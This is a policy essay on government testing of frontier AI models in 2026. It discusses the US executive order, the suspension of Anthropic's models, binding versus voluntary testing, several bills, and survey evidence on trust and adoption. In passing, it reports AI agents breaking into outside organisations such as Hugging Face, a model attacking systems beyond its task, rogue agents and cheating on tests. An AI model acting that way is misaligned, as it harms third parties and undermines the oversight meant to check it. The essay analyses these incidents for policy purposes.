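Some of the sharpest criticism of the scheme comes from people who share the administration's dislike of regulation. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the June order a step in the right direction. But he told Vigliarolo (2026) in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* that its vague criteria and the government's say over trusted partners could allow "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which also favours free markets, praised the rejection of licensing, but its fellow Wayne Crews warned in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* that cooperation on cyber security could become "industrial policy by another name".

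Early access is valuable, so it is reasonable to fear that officials could abuse their choice of partners. A security company that receives a model like Mythos weeks before its competitors can build products on it first, and a bank can repair its systems sooner. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners, and Mondaq's briefing advises infrastructure companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of selection. A company that depends on officials for access also has a reason not to criticise them. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical case in which the government gives the Republican National Committee a model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. There is no public evidence that officials have abused the choice of partners, but because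 the framework is secret, a company they left out would have trouble finding out why.

The same discretion weakens the administration's case against safety rules. Just Security argues that large developers gain from the order because they help to design the framework and choose the partners, while smaller firms have to catch up. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market group, told Lennett that open-ended orders can lead officials towards controlling "content-related matters". A secret review run by the executive protects against these dangers no better than the safety mandates Lutnick attacked.

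Whether companies can really refuse became a practical question on 12 June, ten days after the signing, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not easily separate those users from the rest, so it shut off both models for all customers. The department withdrew the directive on 30 June. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced as "bad news". In July, the administration gave the company a "green light" for a broad launch, according to Axios reporting cited by the Center for American Progress.

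*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) concluded that the voluntary scheme had become "a licensing system in disguise", and in some ways worse than an FDA for AI. A licensing agency set up by Congress would have to give public reasons and allow an appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Londoño says the government relied on verbal evidence about a jailbreak that another company had reported, without a published expert evaluation. If he is right, the government acted without a demonstrated danger, which its own approach requires.

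The administration has a partial defence. The order's bar on licensing applies only to its own section on new models, so using separate export powers did not violate it. The framework did not yet exist in June, and even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But Anthropic was in a long dispute with the Pentagon, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a decision was made for security or as a reprisal.

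By Londoño's own account, Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials, who assured the company that it was safe, so his claim that the episode shows what happens to companies that refuse testing goes too far. The episode is better evidence that cooperation gives a company no protection. That may be worse for the research, because a developer has less reason to show officials a weakness if they may later use it to shut the product down. Companies have still kept taking part. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and Altman called the process "productive", though his praise doesn't show whether the company felt free to refuse.

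As a remedy, Londoño proposes a statute that would limit its published criteria to significant risks and place checks on the officials who apply them. The statute would formally contain more regulation than Trump's order, but Londoño expects it to leave the government with less arbitrary power over AI companies than it has now.

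## Security research as reassurance without power

Londoño wants a statute to limit officials' power over AI companies, while other critics want one because government testers have too little power over them. These critics argue that a body that can only request access and give advice offers the public unjustified reassurance, so testing must be binding. Others object to the subject matter, saying that when governments recast AI safety as security, they dropped harms such as discrimination and tied the work to defence. The complaints about power and subject matter have different remedies, because governments could widen the testers' remit without giving them more power, or the reverse.

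### Discrimination and defence

Khlaaf (2025) is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. After Kyle renamed the British institute in February 2025, she took its new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning its attention to frontier AI in defence, just as the major AI companies were announcing national security work. She warned that frontier models have inherent cyber weaknesses and that adversaries can extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the possibility that the British institute would investigate these risks, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to the systems being declared safe too early. She argued that such flaws are hard to patch, so the evaluators must be independent and insulated from industry partnerships.

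The complaint about discrimination rests on the institute's remit, from which Kyle excluded bias. Khlaaf's statement does not mention discrimination. A biased model that sorts job applications or benefit claims can harm thousands of people, few of whom will find out. The institute's scientists often see models before release, and if they do not look for bias then, probably nobody else in government will.

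Ministers could answer that equality law already applies to an employer who uses a biased tool, and that a court can compensate a rejected applicant but cannot undo an epidemic. This is a fair reason for a small institute to study irreversible harms first, but a weaker reason for leaving bias to other bodies, because they lack the same access to the models.

On defence, the institute's later publications partly answer Khlaaf, since its reports on broken safeguards and on GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulations are hardly reassuring. But these tests examine what a criminal could do with a model, or what the model might do unasked, and do not show whether an army can safely rely on it.

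The institute also falls short of Khlaaf's standard of insulation. The government partners with Anthropic, and OpenAI and Microsoft support the institute's Alignment Project. Full insulation is hard while testers need the companies' goodwill to access the models. A legal right of access would remove that dependence, so her argument also partly supports the critics who want binding tests.

American testing has a similar problem inside government. Under the June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps to set the classified threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no qualified outsider can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, because they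 already hold defence contracts and do not depend on developers' money. The agencies would keep the final decision. This would add a check on the NSA, but a developer could still decline to take part.

### The argument for binding tests

Critics who accept the focus on security can set out their case in five steps:

1. People take the existence of a government testing body as a sign that the AI systems on sale are acceptably safe.
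2. They are right to do so only if a serious finding usually leads the developer to repair, delay or withdraw the model.
3. A body that can only request access and give advice cannot make this happen. A developer can withhold a model, ignore a finding or release the model before the tests are finished.
4. The public therefore gets more comfort than the tests justify, and legislators feel less pressure to do more.
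5. Governments should make testing compulsory and give someone the power to stop a release.

The third step is true of both the British and American institutes. The first is a guess about public opinion, and people who have never heard of the institutes cannot be falsely reassured by them. The argument's weakness is the move from the fourth step to the fifth, because research can protect people even if no one has the power to stop a release.

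Developers are the first to use the findings. A company that learns of a jailbreak before release has its own reasons to fix it, including its customers and reputation. Buyers can use published findings too. A bank that learns a model attacks systems outside its task can restrict the model's access. Legislators also need evidence to write sensible laws, and Burnham read from the AI Security Institute's letter when he told MPs about the risk of losing control. Even some advocates of compulsory tests say the main benefit is information. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want a federal body to examine advanced models for threats to infrastructure, jobs and civil liberties. In a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases, both say the results would inform the public, and Hawley says they would also inform Congress.

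But the research is less useful if companies choose which models to submit. A developer that expects a good result has good reason to submit its model, while one that suspects a problem may prefer not to find out, or not to let the government find out. A legal duty to give access would fix this, even if testers had no power beyond publishing their findings. The critics' argument therefore supports compulsory access more strongly than a power to block releases.

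The case for a power to block models is that they can harm people who never chose to use them. A buyer can act on published findings, but those findings do much less for a hospital that a stranger attacks with someone else's AI system. The outside organisations that AI agents entered in the summer of 2026 had no say in how the developers tested those agents. Repairing a model later also does nothing about a biological weapon that someone has already made with its help.

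The American government stopped two Anthropic models in June 2026 without a published test result, while its testing centre has no power to act on its own results. A binding law could require officials to have evidence before they intervene and give them clear power to intervene once they have it.

### Powers in Europe and a proposal in Britain

The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, although the EU postponed the separate duties for high-risk uses. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

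The Commission can ask a developer for documents. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access or disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

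Under the Act, a developer must tell the Commission that it has a model above the threshold, and can then release the model without approval. This avoids a queue of finished models waiting for officials, but the Commission may intervene only after people have started to use a model. By then it may be too late to recall an open-weight model.

Britain has no equivalent. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator. A regulator with a broad remit could deal with discrimination as well as security, and so answer both groups of critics. Parliament would also have to decide whether to make the AI Security Institute part of the regulator. If it did, the institute might gain the right to demand models, but companies would then be talking to the body that could punish them. If the institute stayed separate, it could remain a research body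 whose findings the regulator acts on.

Ministers do not have to accept a committee's recommendations, and two weeks later Narayan was still saying he would not legislate for the sake of it. The government has nevertheless threatened a transparency law, which suggests it is not sure voluntary access will last.

### The bills in Congress

The American bills differ on who should do the testing. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026, would give the job to the NSA. MeriTalk reports that a developer would have to give the agency a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing it and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help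 with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* specifies that it could extend the review only once, by another 30 days. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but it could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

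That last provision protects developers from an agency that delays a product by doing nothing. It also makes the public's protection depend on how many qualified people the NSA has. If several companies submitted models in the same month, the least-examined ones could go on sale because time had run out. By MeriTalk's account, the review also does not cover loss of human control, although that summer's rogue agents had made it a practical concern.

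A second bill would establish the Commerce Department's testing centre in law. FedScoop notes in *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* that Congress has never formally authorised the centre, which helps explain how a commerce secretary could rename and redirect it by announcement. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June, with $20 million a year for the centre, twice its current budget. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because, he said, nobody could yet know how much the centre needed.

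The bill would give the centre a basis in law, which would make it harder to close after an unwelcome finding. The centre's tests would still not be binding, and a developer could refuse to show it a model. The bill came from a wider draft, under which the centre would write voluntary guidelines and evaluate AI systems. By mid-September the bill had not reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

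The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. Its duties increase with the developer's size. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
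| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly outside audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier to judge whether it has reduced catastrophic risk enough |

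The verifiers would be private organisations, licensed by a new under secretary of commerce, and could see a company's unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The company could face a fine of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

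No federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. This is close to the remedy Londoño proposed after the June episode, although officials might still use export powers if they gave a different reason.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an acceptable level of risk reduction as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A very useful model could therefore pass with a risk that would fail a less useful one. Private safety verifiers would have to weigh benefits against danger, which is the central question of innovation policy. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate either, and the developer that pays the verifier has an incentive to overstate the benefits.

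Another weakness of the bill is that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods allowed a company to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, officials could not bring that company under the law without a new act of Congress.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the bill for overriding state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If the secretary has to wait until then, there may be little time left to prevent it.

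The midterm elections on 3 November changed the bill's prospects by giving Democrats majorities in both houses. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote. Instead, on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text is not yet public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte.

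All three bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. The new majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, fall short of the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for a frontier model safety law, but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

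### Why OpenAI asked for compulsory tests

OpenAI, one of the companies that such laws would cover, has asked for compulsory testing. On the day Trump signed the June order, it published a strategy paper, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", which called for a binding national framework. The framework would require the American testing centre to examine the most powerful models before release, and would include independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety.

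The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggested a mixture of real concern and self-interest. Large companies can most easily afford a compulsory review, and the rules might keep cheaper Chinese open models out of the American market. That suspicion is reasonable, but how much a law favours large firms depends on how Congress writes it. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on companies that have spent at least $10 billion, so a start-up would escape them. A law that made every developer wait for a government test would favour OpenAI much more. A rule that suits OpenAI may still be a good one, given that within six weeks of the paper, OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

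### Immature tests and unwilling companies

Governments that prefer voluntary testing reply, first, that binding rules would lock immature tests into law. They have good reason to worry, given the AI Security Institute's experience with computing limits and cheating in 2026. A law with a pass mark based on the Institute's earlier tests would have been out of date within months, and companies might have trained their models to reach that mark.

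This is an argument against writing a particular test into a statute. Legislators can require testing and leave the methods to people who can revise them, as the AI Act does when it refers to the state of the art. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, agrees that "freezing" rules would fail. He wants competing verifiers to improve their own methods, with the government able to revoke the licence of any whose work proves unreliable. But a flexible standard gives more discretion to whoever applies it, and a company may not know in advance what it has to do to pass. Congress would have to accept some of the uncertainty that free-market critics dislike in the June order.

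The second reply is that governments would lose developers' cooperation if they used compulsion. At present, a developer's engineers can explain results that puzzle the testers. Governments can legally require a developer to hand over a model and documents, but it is much harder to require candour. If a bad result could keep a product off the market, a company might send lawyers instead of engineers to meet the testers, and stop looking for faults it would have to disclose.

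OpenAI's request for compulsory tests counts against this, though a company may welcome a law in principle and still resist a particular order. The voluntary system has also given companies reasons to be guarded, as Anthropic's experience in June showed. The American government's resistance goes beyond laws that would set tests. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House opposed as "unfixable" a Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

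Governments could keep companies more candid by separating the people who study a model from those who decide what happens to it. American air accident investigators can demand records and wreckage, but a different agency decides whether to ground an aircraft. The FRONTIER Act similarly separates the verifier from the commerce secretary. Gottheimer doubts that private organisations can replace government reviews, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. But his bill would have the NSA both examine the model and write the recommendations on which its release depends, so a company's engineers would have to explain the model's weaknesses to the agency that could hold it back.

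## Whether security research raises trust and trust raises adoption

Government testing, voluntary or compulsory, can help the economy in the way British ministers describe only if people hear about it, trust AI more as a result, and then use AI when they otherwise would not have. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that record opinions at one point in time. These surveys can show that people who trust AI also use it more, but not whether they trusted it before they started using it.

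### Awareness of the testing bodies

The simplest way to find out whether people know the testing bodies would be to show a random sample of adults and business managers a list of public bodies and ask which ones they recognise. The list should include an invented body, because some people claim to recognise names they have never seen.

Indirect evidence suggests that few people would recognise the AI Security Institute. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They found that 83% of respondents knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country, although the EU's AI Act had entered into force in 22 of those countries. People are probably even less likely to know of a small research body that has changed its name.

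News coverage may not help much. DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) reports the UK government's tracker survey of 4,947 adults, conducted online in July and August 2024. In the previous six months, 44% had noticed a news story about the use of data, but 52% of those could not remember what it was about.

Low awareness matters less if the findings reach the people who decide how an organisation uses AI, such as a bank's security staff.

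It also matters who presents the findings. In the tracker, 76% of respondents generally trusted academic researchers to act in their best interest, and 67% trusted regulators, but only 38% trusted the government. In a later survey, DSIT (2026), 75% of adults had at least a fair amount of trust in university scientists to give accurate information about science and technology, against 38% for ministers and MPs. Governments also use the technology they test, which may not help their credibility. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports a poll of more than 2,000 UK adults for the innovation charity Nesta, in which 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. Ministers have made most of the claims about public confidence, but they might persuade more people by letting the AI Security Institute's scientists present the findings.

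### Effects of testing on trust

To learn whether testing changes trust, researchers have to tell some people about the testing and not others, then compare the two groups. Surveys more often ask people to predict their own reactions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, asked 3,513 UK residents for such predictions. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that the survey was done in November 2024 with a panel recruited by random sampling, which makes the result more reliable than a poll of volunteers.

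But the question was about laws, so the survey is better evidence for a regulator than for a research body.

Gillespie and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with the statement "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…", followed by eight safeguards. On average, 83% agreed. Support was lowest, at 74%, for assurance by an independent third party, the safeguard closest to what a government institute could offer. It was highest, at 86%, for the right to keep one's data out of the system. The wording encourages agreement, since agreeing commits respondents to nothing and few people would say that a safeguard makes no difference to their trust. Seven of the eight safeguards scored between 82% and 86%, so respondents may have been approving of safeguards in general.

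Experiments with labels come closer to testing whether security research raises trust and adoption. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that a label showing that an AI system had passed an audit raised both their trust and their stated willingness to use it. The effect was larger when the stakes were high. This is the most encouraging evidence for the ministers' argument, but the AI Security Institute does not award labels, and people who say they would use a system may not pay for it.

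TechRound's *Public don't trust tech companies, reports find* describes a Nesta consultation about Magic Notes, an AI tool for social care. Support rose as participants learned how the tool worked and how people reviewed it, so the rise cannot be credited to the reviews alone.

Ministers might also point to Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model of the factors associated with trust in AI. The strongest factor, with a coefficient of 0.62, combined a belief that current laws are adequate with confidence that companies, governments and other organisations will use AI in the public interest. Expected benefits had a coefficient of 0.23, and concern about risks had one of −0.08. However, the strong association is unsurprising, because confidence that organisations will use AI well is close to trust in AI itself. The researchers also relied on theory to decide which factors influence which,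 and answers collected at one time cannot confirm that choice.

The figure for risk is a problem for the ministers' argument, because if concern about risks is so weakly related to trust, research that eases this concern may not raise trust much.

### Why people and firms do not use AI

Security research can increase adoption only if distrust is stopping people from using AI and testing can reduce that distrust. Surveys differ widely on how common distrust is, partly because they cover different groups.

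DSIT's official UK survey collected usable answers from 30,698 adults at randomly chosen addresses between November 2025 and March 2026. Those who had not used generative AI for three months could choose several reasons for not using it. Gilbert and Zandermann (2025), in *What the UK Thinks About AI*, analysed a May and June 2025 poll of 3,727 UK adults that also put the question to AI users. They wrote for the Tony Blair Institute, which wants faster adoption.

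For businesses, the official British source is DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*. Technopolis Group, one of its contractors, lists a lack of identified need and limited skills as the top barriers to adoption, with ethical concerns, cost and unclear regulation also common. Nasstar, an IT supplier, quotes some of the percentages in its blog post *The AI skills gap uncovered*. YouGov's *Will AI replace traditional software tools for small businesses in the UK?* covers small firms that already use software products.

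| Source | Who answered | No need or interest | Distrust, accuracy or privacy | Skills or knowledge | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | UK adults online who had not used generative AI for three months | 44% prefer to do without it | 33% privacy or security; 31% accuracy | 32% | No figure |
| Gilbert and Zandermann | UK adults, including users | No overall figure | 38% distrust AI content; 32% privacy | No figure | 15% |
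| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees in 47 countries who never use AI at work | 58% not useful or required | 12% | 14% | 12%, including lack of access |
| Nasstar, from the DSIT business survey | UK businesses | The most common answer | No figure | 60% | 23% |
| YouGov | Small UK firms that use software | No figure | 65% reliability; 51% security or privacy | 29% training | 30% switching |

When researchers surveyed only people who do not use AI, the most common answer was that they did not need it or preferred to do without it. Distrust was the most common answer in the two polls of wider groups. People who check everything a chatbot tells them may distrust it and still use it every day, so a poll that includes them will overstate how many people avoid AI because they distrust it.

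The kind of distrust also matters. Gilbert and Zandermann's summary calls the leading barrier "lack of trust in AI", but respondents chose a lack of trust in AI *content*, meaning that they doubted the systems' output. The institute's tests for dangerous abilities do not resolve that doubt. In the same poll, 59% saw AI as a risk to national security, a concern closer to the institute's work, but people with that concern can still use a chatbot for everyday tasks such as writing a letter.

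*Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*, which is based on a survey of 1,320 small and medium-sized firms by the research company Strand Partners, supports the same conclusion. One in five of the firms used AI regularly. The foreword describes the barriers as "practical rather than ideological" and lists cost, skills and "a need to see proof that it works". The need for proof is a form of distrust, but a free trial would probably satisfy it better than a report on cyber attacks.

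*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of the US Census Bureau's business survey, also found that firms' most common reason for not adopting AI was that it did not apply to their business. The data end in February 2024, before AI agents became common, so many of those firms might answer differently now.

Firms that already use AI still have trouble expanding its use. The Next Web's *UK AI adoption widening not deepening* (2026), which covers official figures from June 2026, quotes an industry commentator who blames business culture as much as technology. Nasstar reports that in the DSIT business survey, 54% of firms already using AI said limited skills kept them from using it more widely.

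An example with invented numbers shows how security testing can have only a small effect on adoption, even when many firms cite trust as a barrier. Of 100 firms that do not use AI, 70 lack the need, the money or the skills, and 30 cite trust. Twenty of the 30 worry about wrong answers or their customers' data, which the tests do not cover. The other 10 worry that criminals could take over an AI agent, and the test results satisfy them. Five of these 10 then adopt AI, while the other five find that they still cannot afford it. Testing has therefore led 5% of the non-adopters to adopt AI, and a minister who quoted 30% as the possible gain would have overstated it sixfold. If only half of the 10 heard of the tests, the expected gain would be two or three firms.

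Five firms could still matter a lot if one of them were a bank. Surveys that count a bank and a corner shop equally may understate the economic value of security research, because large regulated organisations probably care most about security.

### Trust and use across countries

People in countries with more trust in AI use it more. According to Gillespie and colleagues, 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI systems and 80% use AI regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. Among individual employees, trust in AI at work has a correlation of 0.46 with how often they use it, so differences in trust statistically account for about a fifth of the variation in use (0.46² ≈ 0.21).

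None of this shows whether trust increases AI use or use increases trust. Gilbert and Zandermann found that weekly users are more optimistic about AI, but they accept that this may be circular, since using AI can also increase trust. Comparisons between countries have a sampling problem too. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed people through online panels between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, and in poorer countries such panels probably reach younger and better educated people, who trust and use AI more in every country.

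Changes over time are harder to reconcile with the ministers' argument. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. Over the same period, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, and it rose in every country. ChatGPT had arrived by then, and people could use it for free and found it useful. Use might have grown faster if trust had not fallen, but it did not need rising trust to grow.

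Some of the largest increases were in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, where the share of employees using AI at work rose from 34–37% in 2022 to 58–66% in 2024. Britain's institute opened during that period, but use grew by a similar amount in Australia, which did not yet have one. Comparing so few countries cannot rule out a small effect from testing, but a large one should have been visible.

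Unease about AI still coexists with heavy use. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), based on a survey in 32 countries, reports that excitement and nervousness are almost equally common, often in the same people. After the American midterm elections, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, cited polls in which 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He also said that four in five wanted to keep safety rules even if this slowed development. He did not give the sample sizes or exact questions, so his figures are best treated as approximate.

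Even if trust raised adoption, the growth ministers promise might come slowly. Technopolis Group reports that 75% of British businesses using AI said it had improved productivity, but 77% had not yet seen a measurable rise in revenue. These figures are based on managers' own judgements, with no comparison to similar firms that did not adopt AI.

### O'Neill on trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that governments and institutions should not aim to increase trust at all, because people who trust a swindler are worse off for it. In her view, people should trust those who deserve it and no one else. She made this case in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later talks.

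O'Neill considers people or institutions trustworthy at a particular task if they are competent, honest and reliable in doing it. Institutions can work on those qualities and offer evidence that others can check, but they cannot produce trust, because other people decide whether to give it.

A testing institute that aimed to win trust would be tempted to hold back findings that frightened people, while one that aimed to be trustworthy would publish its methods and mistakes, along with results that embarrassed the government or a partner company. The UK government says that it publishes tested evidence to build trust, which is compatible with O'Neill's view as long as the evidence includes the bad news. If an honest report showed that an AI system was less safe than people had thought, and their trust in it then fell, the institute would have done its job well by O'Neill's standard, but ministers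 who measured it by the level of public trust would count the result as a failure.

### What ministers said about beef

British ministers put reassurance first in their response to BSE, or "mad cow disease", and it ended badly. Government scientists identified this fatal brain disease of cattle in late 1986. In 1989 an expert committee advised that BSE was most unlikely to endanger humans, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers repeated the first part of that advice more often than the second.

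In May 1990, after a cat had died of a disease similar to BSE, the government's chief medical officer said everyone could eat British beef safely. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a hamburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of television cameras. As late as December 1995, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said there was "no conceivable risk". On 20 March 1996 he had to tell the House of Commons that BSE was the most likely explanation for ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which destroys the brain. Within days the European Union banned exports of British beef. The human disease eventually killed more than 170 people in Britain.

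The official inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials had believed the risk was remote, and were so anxious to prevent a scare that they played down their uncertainty. Phillips concluded that the "campaign of reassurance was a mistake", and that the public felt betrayed when the truth came out.

The reassurance also made people less safe. In 1989 the government had banned the most dangerous cattle offal from human food, but it did not make clear to the people applying the ban that human lives might depend on it. Phillips found that the precautions were sensible, but that the government sometimes introduced them late and did not always enforce them properly. If ministers told hospitals and banks that government testing had made AI safe, those organisations would likewise have less reason to limit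 what an AI agent can reach on their networks.

Britain has so far been more open about the dangers of AI, although the 2025 promise that the institute would ensure public confidence is closer to the language of 1990.

The beef case also contains the best argument for the ministers' position, which is that a disaster can destroy demand for a product almost overnight, and that demand may take years to recover. Gilbert and Zandermann make the same point with the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, after which Germany announced that it would close all its reactors. The argument from resilience rests on the benefit of preventing such a disaster. Surveys of today's barriers cannot detect this benefit, because the disaster has not happened.

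### Whether bad news protects trust later

Phillips thought openness about uncertainty was the way to earn credibility, and experiments on vaccines give this some support. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. People who read an open account of its drawbacks became less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it lowered their trust.

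The same could happen with AI. A report that a new model attacks systems it was told to leave alone may put some firms off using the model and still improve their opinion of the institute. They would then have more reason to believe the institute if it later reported that the developer had fixed the problem. However, the vaccine experiments measured immediate reactions, so it is still a guess, though a reasonable one, that the extra trust lasts until it is needed.

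People may also remember a reported flaw without ever hearing that it was fixed. In the DSIT tracker, 56% of those who recalled a news story about data said it portrayed the use of data negatively, and 19% said it did so positively. The institute could reduce this problem by waiting to publish until a fix exists, provided the delay does not leave users exposed, or by saying in the same report what users should do.

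### A trial that could settle the matter

To find out whether testing increases adoption, researchers would have to decide at random which firms learn about it and then record what the firms do. The Office for National Statistics could draw a sample of firms that do not use AI from the official business register. Every firm would receive the same factual guide to AI products, and chance would decide which of four versions it got:

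- the guide alone;
- the guide with a full account of government tests, failures included, signed by the institute's scientists;
- the guide with a minister's reassuring summary of the same tests;
- the guide with an offer of free training that cost as much per firm as the testing information.

After a month, researchers would ask the firms how much they trusted AI and, separately, how much they trusted the institute. Halfway through the year, they would send a random half of each group a factual report of a real AI incident, to see whether firms that had earlier read about the failures kept more of their trust than firms that had read the minister's summary. At the end of the year, they would use invoices and usage records to count the firms using AI.

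The trial would have to be large. If 10% of the firms with only the guide adopted AI within the year, researchers would need about 700 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise to 11%, they would need almost 15,000 in each group. A government could run a trial of this size, since DSIT wrote to 83,694 addresses for its latest survey of adults.

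Even a trial on this scale could measure only the effect of telling firms about the tests, not the value of the research in preventing accidents. If the training persuaded many more firms than either account of the tests did, ministers who wanted wider adoption would do better to spend the money on training, and would have to justify the institute's budget by the harm its research prevents.

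## Whether safety work slows a domestic AI industry

Security research could be worth its budget even if it brings AI few new users, provided it does not hold back the companies that build AI. Some observers think a government has to choose between safety and competitiveness. When the US government dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a pivot between "two competing visions", one prioritizing risk mitigation and public accountability and the other speed and global competitiveness.

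Whether safety work slows the industry depends on what the government does. Publishing research does not require companies to act. Testing a model with the developer's consent may delay its release, and binding rules can lead to legal costs, audits and fines. Most of the economic evidence is about binding rules, so it cannot show that a government laboratory slows companies down by giving away software.

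### Research that obliges no one

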